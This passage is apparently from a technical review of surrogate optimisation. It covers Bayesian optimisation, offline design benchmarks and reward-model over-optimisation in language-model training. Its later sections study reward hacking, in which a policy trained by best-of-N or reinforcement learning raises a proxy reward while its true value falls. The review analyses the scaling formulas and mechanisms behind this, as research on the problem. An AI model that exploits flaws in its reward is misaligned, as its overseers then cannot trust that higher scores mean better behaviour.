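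Kim and Choi turn this into a bound on the difference in true value between the candidate at the highest peak and the one that the climbs find. For any positive numbers a and b, the difference is smaller than a · b with probability at least

1 − D(1 − p)ᴺ/a − M/b,

where D is the greatest distance within the search space and M limits how steeply the objective can change. The bound is loose. At p = 0.3, if we want it to hold with a probability of 90%, it takes 17 climbs before it improves on the obvious limit of D · M. It is also a bound on the size of the difference, without regard to its direction, so it leaves open the possibility that the lower peak is the better place to measure.

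*mlr3mbo* (Becker, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), a paper presenting a software package for Bayesian optimisation, describes the evidence on this question as mixed. Some researchers argue that exact maximisation wastes computing time because the surrogate is usually wrong. In the package's own benchmarks, however, a stronger search with a sufficient budget helped more often than not. Tripp and Hernández-Lobato's work on molecules also suggests that stronger search helps, although they changed several things at once.

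### A better solver that found the optimum less often

Georgiou, Jungen and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic Global Optimization of the Acquisition Function in Bayesian Optimization*, found a case in which the most thorough search did worst. They minimise their objective, so they search for the lowest value of the lower confidence bound, μ − κσ. This is the optimistic score with the sign reversed, so a large σ still makes a candidate more attractive.

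Their main test function was the Müller-Brown potential, a surface over two variables with three valleys, one of them deeper than the others. Each run began with three measured points, κ = 2 and no measurement noise. They compared three ways of optimising the acquisition function:

- The local solver descends from a single starting point, drawn at random from 20 candidates with a preference for those with good scores.
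- The multi-start solver does this five times and keeps the best result.
- The global solver, a program called MAiNGO, works through the whole region and can in principle prove that no better point exists. Georgiou and colleagues stopped each search after 30 minutes and took the best point found by then, which spot checks suggested was close to the true optimum.

A run ended when the next candidate was very close to a measured point, or fairly close to one whose value was near the best so far.

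From one set of three starting points, the loop reached the deepest valley in 29% of 80 runs with the local solver, 19% of 80 with the multi-start solver, and none of 80 with the global solver. That set was unlucky, as the success rates across 56 different sets were 79%, 80% and 70%, respectively. If the solvers were equally good, differences this large would arise by chance about 3.6% of the time. The gap between the local and multi-start solvers was not statistically significant.

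They then varied κ and the number of starting points:

| κ | Starting points | Local solver | Multi-start solver | Global solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 79% | 80% | 70% |
| 2 | 10 | 83% | 83% | 81% |
| 2 | 20 | 92% | 94% | 90% |
| 3 | 3 | 94% | 97% | 96% |
| Rising from 2.6 to 3.1 over 30 rounds | 3 | 92% | 98% | 100% |
| Rising from 0.3 to 1.6 over 30 rounds | 3 | 53% | 53% | 51% |

At κ = 3 the global solver was no longer at a disadvantage, and raising κ from 2 to 3 improved every solver's results by more than switching solvers did. More starting data also nearly closed the gap. When κ was very small, all three solvers failed about half the time, so a weaker search does little to make up for a poorly chosen κ.

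The regret bound helps explain the failures. Suppose that an exact search keeps returning to a valley it has already measured, where σ is close to zero. The bound of 2κσ(xₜ) then limits the regret to almost nothing, so if a much deeper valley exists elsewhere, the confidence band must have failed there. This is plausible for a surrogate fitted to three points, which contain little information about how quickly the function varies and may leave its σ far too small. Georgiou and colleagues suggest that the weaker solvers compensated by accident, because they sometimes stopped at a minor optimum of the acquisition function in an unexplored area, where the measurement showed that the surrogate was wrong. With a larger κ, the full search explores such areas by design.

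The stopping rule accounts for part of the difference. On the unlucky set, the global solver's runs ended after 16 rounds, while the other solvers' successful runs took 26 to 29 rounds on average. When Georgiou and colleagues limited all runs to 30 rounds, the three solvers had similar success rates across the 56 sets. The global solver's loops settled in a valley and stopped, rather than moving from good designs to bad ones.

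Where all three solvers could succeed, the global solver was usually faster. On the Müller-Brown function with κ = 2, it needed 21.3 rounds on average, compared with 23.3 for multi-start and 23.8 for the local solver. The difference was much larger on the three-dimensional Ackley function, where every run succeeded and the global solver needed 35 rounds, compared with 54 for multi-start and 65 for the local solver. On the four-dimensional Hartmann function, the global solver was again slightly faster, but only 73% of its runs reached the optimum, compared with 74% for multi-start and 80% for the local solver. The global solver is therefore the better choice for a user who trusts the surrogate and κ, if its computing time is acceptable. If the user has three data points and a guess at κ, it would be better to raise κ or collect more data first.

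### Edges and dead regions

A full search can also waste measurements in places where σ is high but the objective is poor, commonly at the edge of the search space. A point there has neighbours on only one side, so the surrogate tends to be less certain about it and the optimistic score is higher. Users often set wide limits to be safe, so the optimum is unlikely to be at the edge. In high dimensions, most of the space is also near an edge. The part of a cube within 1% of its width from some face is 6% of the volume in three dimensions, 18% in ten, and 87% in a hundred.

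*Correcting Boundary Over-Exploration Deficiencies in Bayesian Optimization with Virtual Derivative Sign Observations* (Siivola, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) fixes this by changing the surrogate. When the search proposes a point within 1% of an edge, the method adds an artificial observation to the surrogate that the objective gets worse towards that edge, then searches again without measuring the point. On 100 random three-dimensional functions and 14 functions from a standard library, the method did at least as well as ordinary Bayesian optimisation and varied less from run to run. It uses extra computing time to save measurements, and it relies on the user being right that the optimum is in the interior. A second version can withdraw the artificial observations if the data contradict them.

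The problem is more serious in molecule design. Many methods use a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks trained on known molecules. The encoder turns a molecule into a list of numbers, called a latent point, and the decoder turns a latent point back into a molecule. Bayesian optimisation can then search the latent space like any other continuous space. But the search can propose points anywhere in that space, and the decoder has only learned to handle the regions where the training molecules lie.

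In *Constrained Bayesian Optimization for Automatic Chemical Design*, Griffiths and Hernández-Lobato (2017) added increasing amounts of noise to the latent points of training molecules and tried to decode each resulting point 500 times. Points further from the training data yielded fewer valid molecules, and points chosen by Bayesian optimisation yielded the fewest. In a full run of 1,000 points, fewer than 5% produced a drug-like molecule, even though they counted any valid structure whose text formula had at least about five characters. Far from the data, the decoder often produced methane, perhaps because its formula in that notation is the single letter C, the most common character in the training set.

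This run was closed-loop: the search chose 50 points at a time, and the surrogate was updated with the results before the next batch. The updates still didn't keep the search out of the dead regions, probably because each measurement corrects the surrogate only near that point, and a 56-dimensional space has far more bad neighbourhoods than 1,000 measurements can cover.

Griffiths and Hernández-Lobato then trained a separate network to estimate the probability that a latent point decodes properly, and multiplied the expected improvement by this probability. More than 80% of the chosen points now gave drug-like molecules. The number of distinct new molecules increased only modestly, since many points decoded to the same one, but the average new molecule rose from the 11th percentile of the training data to the 79th on the standard measure of "drug-likeness". They were still trying to maximise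 the score, and the improvement came from making it account for decoding failures, which the surrogate had missed.

Moss, Ober and Diethe (2025), in *Return of the Latent Space COWBOYS*, trace much of the trouble to the shape of the search region. Most methods search a box around the centre of the latent space, on the assumption that the centre is safe. But these autoencoders use a high-dimensional normal distribution as their prior, and almost all of its probability lies in a thin shell about √d from the centre, where d is the number of dimensions. One 128-dimensional autoencoder placed 95% of a sample of its training molecules in a shell 0.06 thick. A box cannot isolate such a shell, so most of what it contains is unlike the training data.

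Their own method fits the surrogate to the molecules themselves and drops the maximisation step. It draws molecules from the autoencoder, favouring those that the surrogate predicts will beat the best result so far. They report better results than latent-space methods when measurements are scarce. This resembles best-of-N in that every candidate comes from a generator trained on real examples, which limits how strange a candidate can be. (Trust regions, which keep the search near good measured points, are another way to limit it.)

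### Search effort with thirty measurements

Průšek, Novozámský and Šroubek (2026), in *Match the Geometry Before the Surrogate*, separate the effect of the search region from that of the search effort. Each run had 30 measurements, about as many as a laboratory might manage in one round of experiments. Five went to starting molecules and 25 to proposals in a 256-dimensional latent space. Some runs searched a box, and others searched only a spherical shell near which the encoder places the roughly 250,000 molecules of a reference set. In each region, the researchers maximised the acquisition function (a form of expected improvement) either by picking the best of 2,048 random candidates or by climbing with gradients from ten promising starting points. Because 2,048 random points cover very little of a 256-dimensional space, the gradient method presumably maximises the function more fully.

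Averaged over 11 design tasks with 40 runs each, the best molecule found had these scores:

| Search region | Best of 2,048 random candidates | Gradient search from ten starts |
|---|---|---|
| Shell | 0.423 | 0.400 |
| Box | 0.393 | 0.399 |

The more thorough search hurt results on the shell and helped slightly in the box, and both effects were statistically significant. Picking points on the shell at random, without a surrogate, gave an average of 0.412. So on the shell, using a surrogate beat random picking when the search was light, but did worse on average when the search was thorough.

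The result counts against the view that more maximisation is always better in a closed loop. It also counts against a simple explanation based on dead regions, since the gradient search never left the shell. One possible explanation is that the shell fixes only a point's distance from the centre, so a gradient search can still find unusual directions in which the surrogate is badly wrong. With 25 proposals in 256 dimensions, there is little chance to correct such errors. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, and the gradient search may have hurt for another reason, such as proposing points too similar to one another. The pattern may also be specific to these tasks. With random candidates, the shell beat the box on only three of nine further tasks, and a second autoencoder showed no clear gain from the shell.

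### What a bad search costs

Without measurement noise, the best result after t rounds is the largest of f(x₁), …, f(xₜ), and another measurement cannot lower it. A search that follows the surrogate's errors can waste measurements on boundary points or on molecules such as methane, or it can get stuck at a poor local optimum. In either case, the best result stops improving but does not get worse. Optimising a policy against a reward model lacks this protection because it changes the policy itself, and developers have no measured best version to return to unless they evaluate the policy during training.

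The protection applies to continuing a given run. It doesn't ensure that a run with a strong solver ends up as well as one with a weak solver, and for the unlucky starting set of Georgiou and colleagues, the run with the strong solver ended up worse. It also doesn't prevent losses from the measurements themselves. Srinivas and colleagues mention choosing advertisements as an application, where every poor choice loses money even if the search eventually finds the best advertisement.

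The protection also depends on the user recommending a measured point, the more prudent of Garnett's two options. Noise weakens the protection because the optimizer's curse applies to noisy readings too, so a new design with a lucky reading can replace a better one. Measuring the leading designs again reduces this error.

More measurements don't help if they measure the wrong quantity. One of the objectives that Griffiths and Hernández-Lobato maximise is based on logP, which indicates how much more readily a molecule dissolves in octanol, an oily alcohol, than in water. They kept it to compare their results with earlier work, but point out that a chemist would want logP within a certain range, not as high as possible. In a search on that objective, the best measured score can never fall, but past some point the molecules become less suitable as drugs.

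## What happens when the surrogate is searched without new measurements?

A closed loop limits the damage from a bad surrogate by measuring each chosen point. Offline optimisation removes that step. Researchers may have no choice, because new measurements can be expensive (making a protein) or dangerous (flying an untested aircraft).

### One dataset, one model, many steps

The simplest offline method is to fit a surrogate f̂ once and run gradient ascent on it. In *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2021), Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues write each step as xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + η∇f̂(xₖ), where xₖ is the design after k steps, ∇f̂ points in the direction that raises the prediction fastest, and η sets the step size.

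The straight-line example from the second section shows what can go wrong. The true value was f(x) = x − x²/4, all the data lay between 0 and 1, and the best line through them was about 0.04 + 0.75x. Gradient ascent on this line with step size η = 0.2 starts from the best known design, x = 1, and increases x by 0.15 per step.

| Steps | Design x | Predicted value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
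| 7 | 2.05 | 1.58 | 1.00 |
| 13 | 2.95 | 2.25 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 4.00 | 3.04 | 0.00 |
| 50 | 8.50 | 6.42 | −9.56 |

The first seven steps actually improve the design. By step 14 it is worse than the starting design, but the predicted values don't show this. A single measurement at x = 4 would have returned 0 instead of the predicted 3.04, and the refitted line would have been much flatter.

In real design problems, a search can leave the data in many more directions. One standard task is to find a brightly fluorescent protein, a chain of 237 amino acids. There are about 10³⁰⁸ such chains, and the dataset has 56,086. Training makes the surrogate's predictions accurate on those chains but does little to control them elsewhere. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Offline Optimizers with Surrogate Sensitivity*, point out that far from the data, a small change to the network's weights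 can change its predictions a lot, and training has no data there to determine which weights are better. Gradient ascent then moves towards designs that the surrogate happens to overrate.

Brookes, Park and Listgarten (2019), in *Conditioning by adaptive sampling for robust design*, tested this on simulated fluorescent proteins. They fitted a Gaussian process to real measurements and treated its predictions as the true values. They then trained neural networks as surrogates on 5,000 sequences from the dimmest fifth of the dataset, and let each search method score up to 10,000 sequences. The methods that optimised only for high scores ended up with sequences that had high predicted values but low true values.

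One of these methods maximised the probability of improvement, a common acquisition function in Bayesian optimisation. Brookes and colleagues note that the same search could run inside an ordinary Bayesian optimisation loop. In that loop, a misleading sequence would have used up one test, but without new measurements it became the final answer. The acquisition function was the same in both cases, so the danger came from the missing measurement.

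Kim and colleagues call this failure "objective hacking" or "reward hacking", a term researchers also use for language models. They argue that estimating the surrogate's uncertainty matters even more offline than in a closed loop, because there is no new data to correct a flawed prediction.

Even new measurements can leave a surrogate partly uncorrected. In *Learning While Searching* (2026), correcting a surrogate at one design per step fixed its predicted value there but not its gradient, and the search stalled. With an additional retraining phase, the gradient pointed in a useful direction at 92% of the tested points on one problem and 79% on another.

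### Lowering the predictions where the search will go

Trabucco and colleagues proposed conservative objective models as a remedy. They leave the search as it is and change how the surrogate learns. Training repeats these steps:

1. Draw designs from the dataset.
2. Run 50 steps of gradient ascent from each one on the current model. The end points are designs that the model probably overrates.
3. Adjust the network to fit the measured values, while also lowering its predictions at the end points and raising them on the dataset.

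The third step minimises

½ · E_data[(f̂(x) − y)²] + α · (E_found[f̂(x)] − E_data[f̂(x)]),

where y is the measured value, E_data is an average over the dataset, E_found is an average over the end points, and α sets the strength of the correction. The end points change as the model changes, so each round of training targets the current errors. When training is over, the search starts from the best known design and again takes 50 steps. Matching the two numbers keeps the search in the region where training has lowered the predictions.

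In the straight-line example, suppose the data are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let b be the slope of the line. Fifty steps with η = 0.2 move a design by 10b. The squared error pulls the slope towards 0.75 with a force of (0.75 − b)/12, and the correction pulls it down with a force of α · 10b. The two forces balance at b = 0.75/(1 + 120α).

| α | Slope | Final design | Predicted value | True value |
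|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 8.50 | 6.42 | −9.56 |
| 0.01 | 0.34 | 4.41 | 1.75 | −0.45 |
| 0.05 | 0.11 | 2.07 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1.12 | 0.42 | 0.81 |

With α = 0.05, the search stops almost exactly at the optimum. With a weak correction it still overshoots, and with a strong one it barely moves beyond the data. The measurements between 0 and 1 aren't enough to determine which α is right, because that depends on how f behaves beyond that range.

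Trabucco and colleagues prove that if α is large enough, the average prediction at the end points is no higher than their average true value. (The proof assumes that the true function doesn't change too steeply and uses a simplified theory of neural networks.) The last two rows of the table satisfy this condition, but one search finds the optimum while the other gains only 0.06. So the theorem guarantees that predictions aren't too high on average, but not that the search finds a good design.

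In practice, they chose a limit on the gap between the two averages instead of choosing α directly, and training adjusted α to keep the gap within that limit. They rescaled all the data to a common range, then used one limit for all continuous tasks and another for all discrete ones.

### The 2021 comparison with plain ascent

They tested the method on seven tasks from Design-Bench, a public collection of offline problems. Each method proposed 128 designs per run, and the researchers looked up or simulated the true values. The table shows averages over eight runs, and higher is better.

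| Task | Design | Best in dataset | Plain ascent, best of 128 | Plain ascent, median | Conservative model, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF Bind 8 | DNA sequence of 8 letters | 0.439 | 0.977 | 0.609 | 0.497 |
| UTR | DNA sequence of 50 letters | 0.593 | 0.695 | 0.593 | 0.608 |
| Superconductor | Material described by 86 numbers | 0.399 | 0.518 | 0.476 | 0.386 |
| Ant | Robot body described by 60 numbers | 0.565 | 0.293 | 0.134 | 0.519 |
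| D'Kitty | Robot body described by 56 numbers | 0.884 | 0.874 | 0.509 | 0.885 |
| Hopper | Robot controller with 5,126 weights | 1.000 | 1.035 | 0.092 | 0.375 |

On the seventh task, the fluorescent protein, the best designs from the two methods tied at 0.864. Averaged over all seven tasks on a normalised scale, the best of 128 designs scored 0.985 for the conservative model and 0.750 for plain ascent. The median scores were 0.590 and 0.464, respectively.

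Plain ascent failed badly on the robot tasks but did well on the others, beating the conservative model's median on TF Bind 8 and Superconductor. So searching a fixed surrogate doesn't always fail, and a correction can worsen results where the surrogate was already good enough.

The comparison with language models depends heavily on whether we use the best design or the median. On Hopper, the best of plain ascent's 128 designs slightly beat the dataset, while the median design scored 0.092. Someone who can test all 128 and keep the best will hardly notice the failure, but that takes 128 new measurements, a round of the closed loop that the setting supposedly rules out. A language model's users receive its typical responses, so the median is the closer counterpart. Judged by the median, even the conservative model fell below the best known design on Superconductor, Ant and Hopper.

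The comparison also included Bayesian optimisation with a form of expected improvement, run against the fixed surrogate. This acquisition function is designed to choose informative measurements, so it is of little use when no measurement follows. The search's best proteins averaged 0.254, although the dataset already contained one at 0.789. On Ant and D'Kitty its medians were 0.567 and 0.883, nearly identical to the best values in the dataset, which suggests that it hardly moved from the designs it started with.

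### True value against the number of steps

The closest counterpart to a reward-model over-optimisation curve is a plot of the true value after each step of gradient ascent on the surrogate. Trabucco and colleagues drew one, using true values that were not available to the search. With an ordinary surrogate, the best true value rose to a good level but soon fell as the steps continued, whereas with a conservative model it rose and stayed high. Plain ascent could therefore do well if stopped at the right step, but finding that step requires the true values. *Design-Bench* (2022) used a fixed number of steps for its gradient-ascent baseline and left choosing that number from the dataset alone to future work.

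The conservative model's stability is an advantage, though it may come partly from settings chosen with hindsight. Dao and colleagues report using true values to find settings for their own method that worked across all tasks, and say they were following the practice of Trabucco and colleagues. Using true values may matter little, since Dao and colleagues found the same settings with a procedure that used only the dataset.

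*Regulatory DNA sequence Design with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) provides curves for both the predicted and the true value. The designs are stretches of DNA that control how active a gene is. A neural network trained on a large set of measurements supplies the "true" values, much as Gao and colleagues used a larger reward model in place of human labellers. The surrogate has the same architecture but was trained on a random half of the measurements with the top 5% of values removed.

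When the researchers ran gradient ascent on sequences for a human blood-cancer cell line, the surrogate's score rose throughout, while the true value rose sharply at first and then dropped. They also used reinforcement learning to adjust a pretrained DNA language model to produce sequences that the surrogate scored highly, which looks even more like preference-based training. In the one run they show, on yeast DNA, the surrogate's score and the true value both climbed steadily for about 80 rounds. The surrogate's score then jumped and kept rising, while the true value spiked briefly and declined.

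This fits the first section's definition of over-optimisation, and it happened with a pretrained generator, a fixed learned score and reinforcement learning. However, it is a single run. The two networks also share an architecture and some training data, so they probably share some errors, and the real gap could be larger than the plotted one.

The same work also contains evidence that this kind of search does not always fail badly. The researchers expected plain gradient ascent to produce poor sequences, but it did surprisingly well. They made the problem harder by training the surrogate only on sequences below the 60th percentile. The top sequences from plain ascent then scored 0.59, 0.52 and 0.48 on three human cell lines. Among the six methods compared, plain ascent scored highest on the first cell line and lowest on the third, but all three scores exceeded the 90th percentile of the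 measured sequences, about 0.45.

This surrogate was trained on no high values, and its predictions stayed well below the true values. It was still useful because gradient ascent depends on the slope of the predictions, not on their level, so a surrogate that greatly underestimates every good design can still lead the search to one.

### What later work changed

Later reviewers have questioned how informative the Design-Bench scores are. Kim and colleagues single out TF Bind 8, where simple gradient ascent gets impressive results because the space is so small. There are only 65,536 DNA sequences of eight letters, and the dataset contains the worse half of them, so a search can't go far from the data. They also criticise Superconductor because its "true" values come from another fitted model, which a search may also be able to exploit.

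Their list of how each task gets its true values suggests a pattern in the 2021 results. Plain ascent did worst on the three robot tasks, which use physics simulations. It did well on TF Bind 8 and on the three tasks whose true values come from a fitted model. Seven tasks are too few to rule out coincidence, and the robot tasks differ in other ways. But if the pattern is real, plain ascent did well partly because the fitted models score its designs too generously. The same concern applies to reward-model experiments in which a larger reward model provides the true values.

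In *SOO-Bench*, a 2025 benchmark, the goal is for a method to stay above the best design in the dataset throughout the search. Its stability measure therefore covers the intermediate designs as well as the final one. This makes the curve of true value against steps part of the score, not just a diagnostic plot. It also suits practical use better than a score at step 50, because a user doesn't know at which step the true value peaks.

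No method has solved this problem. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 methods on five Design-Bench tasks. The paper's own method had the best average rank, 3.1, so it did not come first on every task. A 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML still listed reliable benchmarks among the field's needs.

Qian and colleagues also ask where a surrogate has to be accurate. Average accuracy isn't enough, even for problems that are easy to solve when the objective is known. They cite a theorem by Balkanski and Singer about a family of convex (bowl-shaped) functions with values between 0 and 1. An algorithm can learn these functions accurately on average from a reasonable number of samples, and minimise them quickly if it can evaluate them. But from samples alone, no algorithm can guarantee finding a point whose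 value is much closer than 0.5 to the minimum, because the samples almost never contain the details that determine where the minimum is.

For several standard algorithms, it is provably enough for the surrogate to be accurate along the path of the search. For gradient descent on convex functions, the surrogate's gradients must be accurate at the points the search visits. This requirement is much weaker than accuracy everywhere, and it explains why conservative training concentrates on the end points of ascent. It is still hard to meet, because the path depends on the surrogate and a search that improves on the data soon reaches designs that no one has measured.

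### How far this is from training a language model

Plain gradient ascent returns a design, or a batch of 128, and an engineer can test a recommended design before building it. Preference-based training returns a policy that must answer future prompts. Developers can test only a sample of its responses, so a flaw that the reward model scores highly may reach users before anyone has seen it.

Plain gradient ascent also lacks a starting distribution. It begins at a known design but doesn't model how plausible a new design is, so a few steps can turn a working protein into a chain that doesn't fold. A language model starts out producing mostly fluent text, and the KL penalty discourages it from leaving its starting distribution. Gradient ascent on a raw design will therefore probably go wrong sooner than reinforcement learning on a language model.

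Some offline methods do have such a distribution. Brookes and colleagues first train a generator on the known sequences, which gives each sequence x a probability p(x), and then aim for a new distribution proportional to

p(x) · P(success | x),

where the second factor is the surrogate's probability that x meets the goal. The best policy under a KL penalty has the same form, with exp(r/β) in place of the probability of success. In the protein experiment, this method reached the highest true values of the eight they compared. The DNA language model also has a policy and a starting distribution, although its published training procedure contains no KL penalty, and the diffusion-model methods BRAID and SEIKO likewise start from a pretrained generator.

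None of these experiments uses preference labels. Their surrogates learn from numbers, such as brightness or running speed, and even surrogates trained to rank designs get the rankings from measured values. Those values are normally right, and the surrogates start to go wrong on designs that have not been measured. A reward model can be wrong even about the responses that people compared, because labellers can misjudge them.

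## What does reward-model over-optimisation look like, and does surrogate theory explain its shape?

Measuring over-optimisation in a language model requires the true value of many responses at every stage of the search. Having people judge them all would cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judges. Most later measurements have copied their set-up.

### The 2022 measurement

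The stand-in, which they call the "gold" reward model, has 6 billion parameters. OpenAI had trained it on human preferences for InstructGPT, an early assistant. In the experiment its scores count as the true value by definition. The procedure was:

1. A GPT-3 policy with 1.2 billion parameters, already trained on human-written example answers, writes pairs of responses to a broad range of instructions.
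2. The gold model scores both responses, and the higher-scoring one always counts as preferred. This gives 100,000 comparisons, of which 10,000 are held back for testing.
3. The other 90,000 comparisons train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
4. Best-of-N or reinforcement learning searches each proxy, and the researchers record the proxy score and the gold score as the search continues.

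They shifted all scores so that the starting policy averages zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of one.

Averaged over many prompts, the gold score rose, peaked and fell while the proxy score kept rising. Individual prompts followed this pattern much less closely. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the response with the highest proxy score out of 10 was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it was a sentence about tornadoes, which had a much higher proxy score (0.90 against 0.23) but a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was a sentence about potholes, and its gold score of 0.55 was higher than that of "A sponge". So the gold model makes mistakes too, and the "true value" in these curves is only another reward model's score.

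Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the searched policy and the starting policy. Gao and colleagues found that the gain in true value, R, follows

- R(d) = d(a − bd) for best-of-N, and
- R(d) = d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b are positive numbers fitted to the data. (They write α and β.) They arrived at these formulas by trying several and keeping those that fitted. They doubt that the second one holds near d = 0, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives they tried either extrapolated worse or needed an extra parameter.

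The best-of-N formula was chosen using data only up to N = 1,000, a divergence of about 6, and it then correctly predicted the results of a search up to N = 60,000, a divergence of about 10. The reinforcement-learning formula was also extrapolated from small divergences to large ones, but this was a weaker test because the large-divergence data had already been seen when the formula was chosen.

### Where the curves peak

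For best-of-N, the slope of R is a − 2bd, so R peaks at d = a/(2b), where it equals a²/(4b). (A caption in the paper gives a/(2b) as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) R falls back to zero at d = a/b, twice the distance of the peak and four times its KL divergence.

For reinforcement learning, the slope of R is a − b log d − b. It reaches zero at d = exp(a/b − 1), where R peaks at b · exp(a/b − 1). The gain falls back to zero at d = exp(a/b), where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

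Take a = 1 and b = 0.25 for best-of-N, and a = 0.6 and b = 0.25 for reinforcement learning. These values are invented, but they show the difference between the two curves:

| KL divergence | d | N required | Gain, best-of-N | Gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 147 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 60,000 | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| 16 | 4.00 | 24 million | 0.00 | 1.01 |
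| 50 | 7.07 | out of reach | – | 0.79 |
| 100 | 10.00 | out of reach | – | 0.24 |

Best-of-N peaks at a divergence of 4 and reinforcement learning at 16.4, with almost the same gain. Gao and colleagues also found in their own runs that reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-N to improve the policy and to make it worse.

### What moved the peak, and what did not

Larger reward models did better. For best-of-N, both coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the reward model. For reinforcement learning, the same value of a fitted every size, and only b fell as the reward model grew. Small changes in b have a large effect because b appears inside the exponential. In the example, lowering b from 0.25 to 0.20 moves the peak from a divergence of 16 to 55 and raises the gain there from 1.01 to 1.48.

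More data also helped, but only beyond about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a loss of 0.693 per comparison. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686 and four passes gave 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655. The coefficients varied less regularly with data than with model size. Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons would withstand a search equally well, however they reached that loss, but found only weak evidence for this.

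Policy size had surprisingly little effect on over-optimisation. The policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher true value than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less from the search. But both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy score and true value, although one might expect a more capable policy to exploit the reward model's flaws sooner. This comparison covers only two policy sizes.

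At a given divergence, runs with a KL penalty had a higher proxy score than runs without one, but no measurable advantage in true value. The penalty made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, so its effect on true value was the same as stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings. PPO also has a built-in limit on how far each update can move the policy from its recent version. That limit seemed to lead to less over-optimisation than an explicit KL penalty, but Gao and colleagues do not know why.

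They also worked out what fresh labels might achieve. Suppose developers split a search of total distance d into k equal rounds and retrain the reward model on new comparisons before each round. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is

k · (d/k) · (a − b log(d/k)) = d(a − b log d) + bd log k.

With the coefficients of the example and d = 4, one round gains 1.01, two rounds gain 1.71 and four gain 2.40. The extra term is a rough estimate of what preference-based training would gain from retraining the reward model between rounds. It is probably too high, because the formula predicts unlimited gains as rounds are added. Shorter rounds depend more on the steep start of the curve, where the formula is least believable, and Gao and colleagues say that it must fail below some minimum distance. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues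 (2026), describes a later experiment by Wolf and colleagues in which retraining did slow over-optimisation, with smaller gains in each successive round.

### The rise and the gap

Selection on noise explains the first part of the curve fairly well. With independent normal errors, the regression formula given earlier makes expected true value a fixed share of the proxy score. The highest of N normal scores grows roughly like √(2 log N), and the KL divergence of best-of-N is roughly log N − 1. Both the proxy score and the true value should therefore rise roughly in proportion to d, with a smaller slope for the true value. This accounts for the term a · d and for the gap that widens as the search continues. Gao and colleagues interpret their results this way, but look elsewhere for the cause of the decline, which this model cannot produce.

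Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, reach the same square-root rise without assuming anything about the reward model's errors. They assume that the true values of responses are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, and that the starting policy chooses without regard to true value. They then show that a policy at KL divergence K from the start satisfies

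gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2 for every t > 0.

The bound is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, which gives gain ≤ σ√(2K). Even a perfect reward model cannot beat this.

The data set a second limit on the gain. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses and carry no information about any others. If a fraction p of all responses is relevant to a given prompt, the gain is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). This limit rises slowly with M. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%.

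In this theory, the gain rises with √K and levels off once K exceeds roughly log(pM). It doesn't fall, because the proxy that Aouad and colleagues construct is the posterior mean under a correct prior, which removes the optimizer's curse. A measured decline is therefore a sign that the trained reward model is not such a posterior mean. Its scores must be too high for the responses that an extensive search finds.

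### The decline

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to extremal Goodhart, the failure of extrapolation that the straight-line surrogate illustrated. In their example, longer answers are usually better in the training data, so the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the search then produces answers that are far too long.

A small calculation shows that this can produce their best-of-N formula. Let z be the length of a response, measured in standard deviations from the average, and suppose that z is normally distributed under the starting policy. Let the true value be z − cz², so that extra length helps at first and then hurts. Among the starting policy's responses, the best straight-line prediction of true value has a slope of exactly 1, because z and z² are uncorrelated there. Use that line as the reward model. The best policy under a KL penalty then keeps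 the same spread of lengths but moves the average from 0 to some m, at a divergence of m²/2. So m = √2 · d, and the gain in true value is

m − cm² = √2 · d − 2c · d²,

which has the form d(a − bd). With c = 0.1, the reward model's scores have a correlation of 0.99 with true value on ordinary responses. The true value still peaks at a divergence of 12.5 and is back where it started at 50.

The other candidate is heavy-tailed error. Kwa and colleagues prove that if a reward model's scores have a heavy tail, some policies reach an arbitrarily high average score with almost no KL divergence. These policies behave like the starting policy except that they very rarely produce an enormously overrated response, and a KL penalty offers no protection against them.

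To see whether this could happen in practice, they ran an adversarial search for token sequences that the Starling reward model scores highly. The search found only extremely improbable text with modest scores. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would increase a policy's divergence by about 13 units and its reward by less than 0.03. They conclude that the decline in Gao and colleagues' experiments probably came from errors that depend on true value, but acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones they tested.

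The formulas also count against heavy tails as the whole explanation. Independent heavy-tailed errors can at worst return the true value to its starting level, whereas in both formulas it falls without limit as d grows. But this argument depends on the formulas holding beyond the range of the data.

### What surrogate theory leaves out

The length calculation gives a quadratic only because it assumes the true value is quadratic. It also wrongly predicts that best-of-N and an ideal KL-penalised policy will trace almost the same curve, since both shift z by nearly the same amount at the same divergence. In the experiments, reinforcement learning followed a different formula and needed much more divergence than best-of-N.

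Gao and colleagues suggest that this is because a policy can change in ways that affect neither the proxy score nor the true value but still add to the divergence. When they plotted true value against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. The logarithm in the second formula therefore probably has more to do with how PPO moves a policy than with the reward model's errors, and it does not follow from any result about surrogates.

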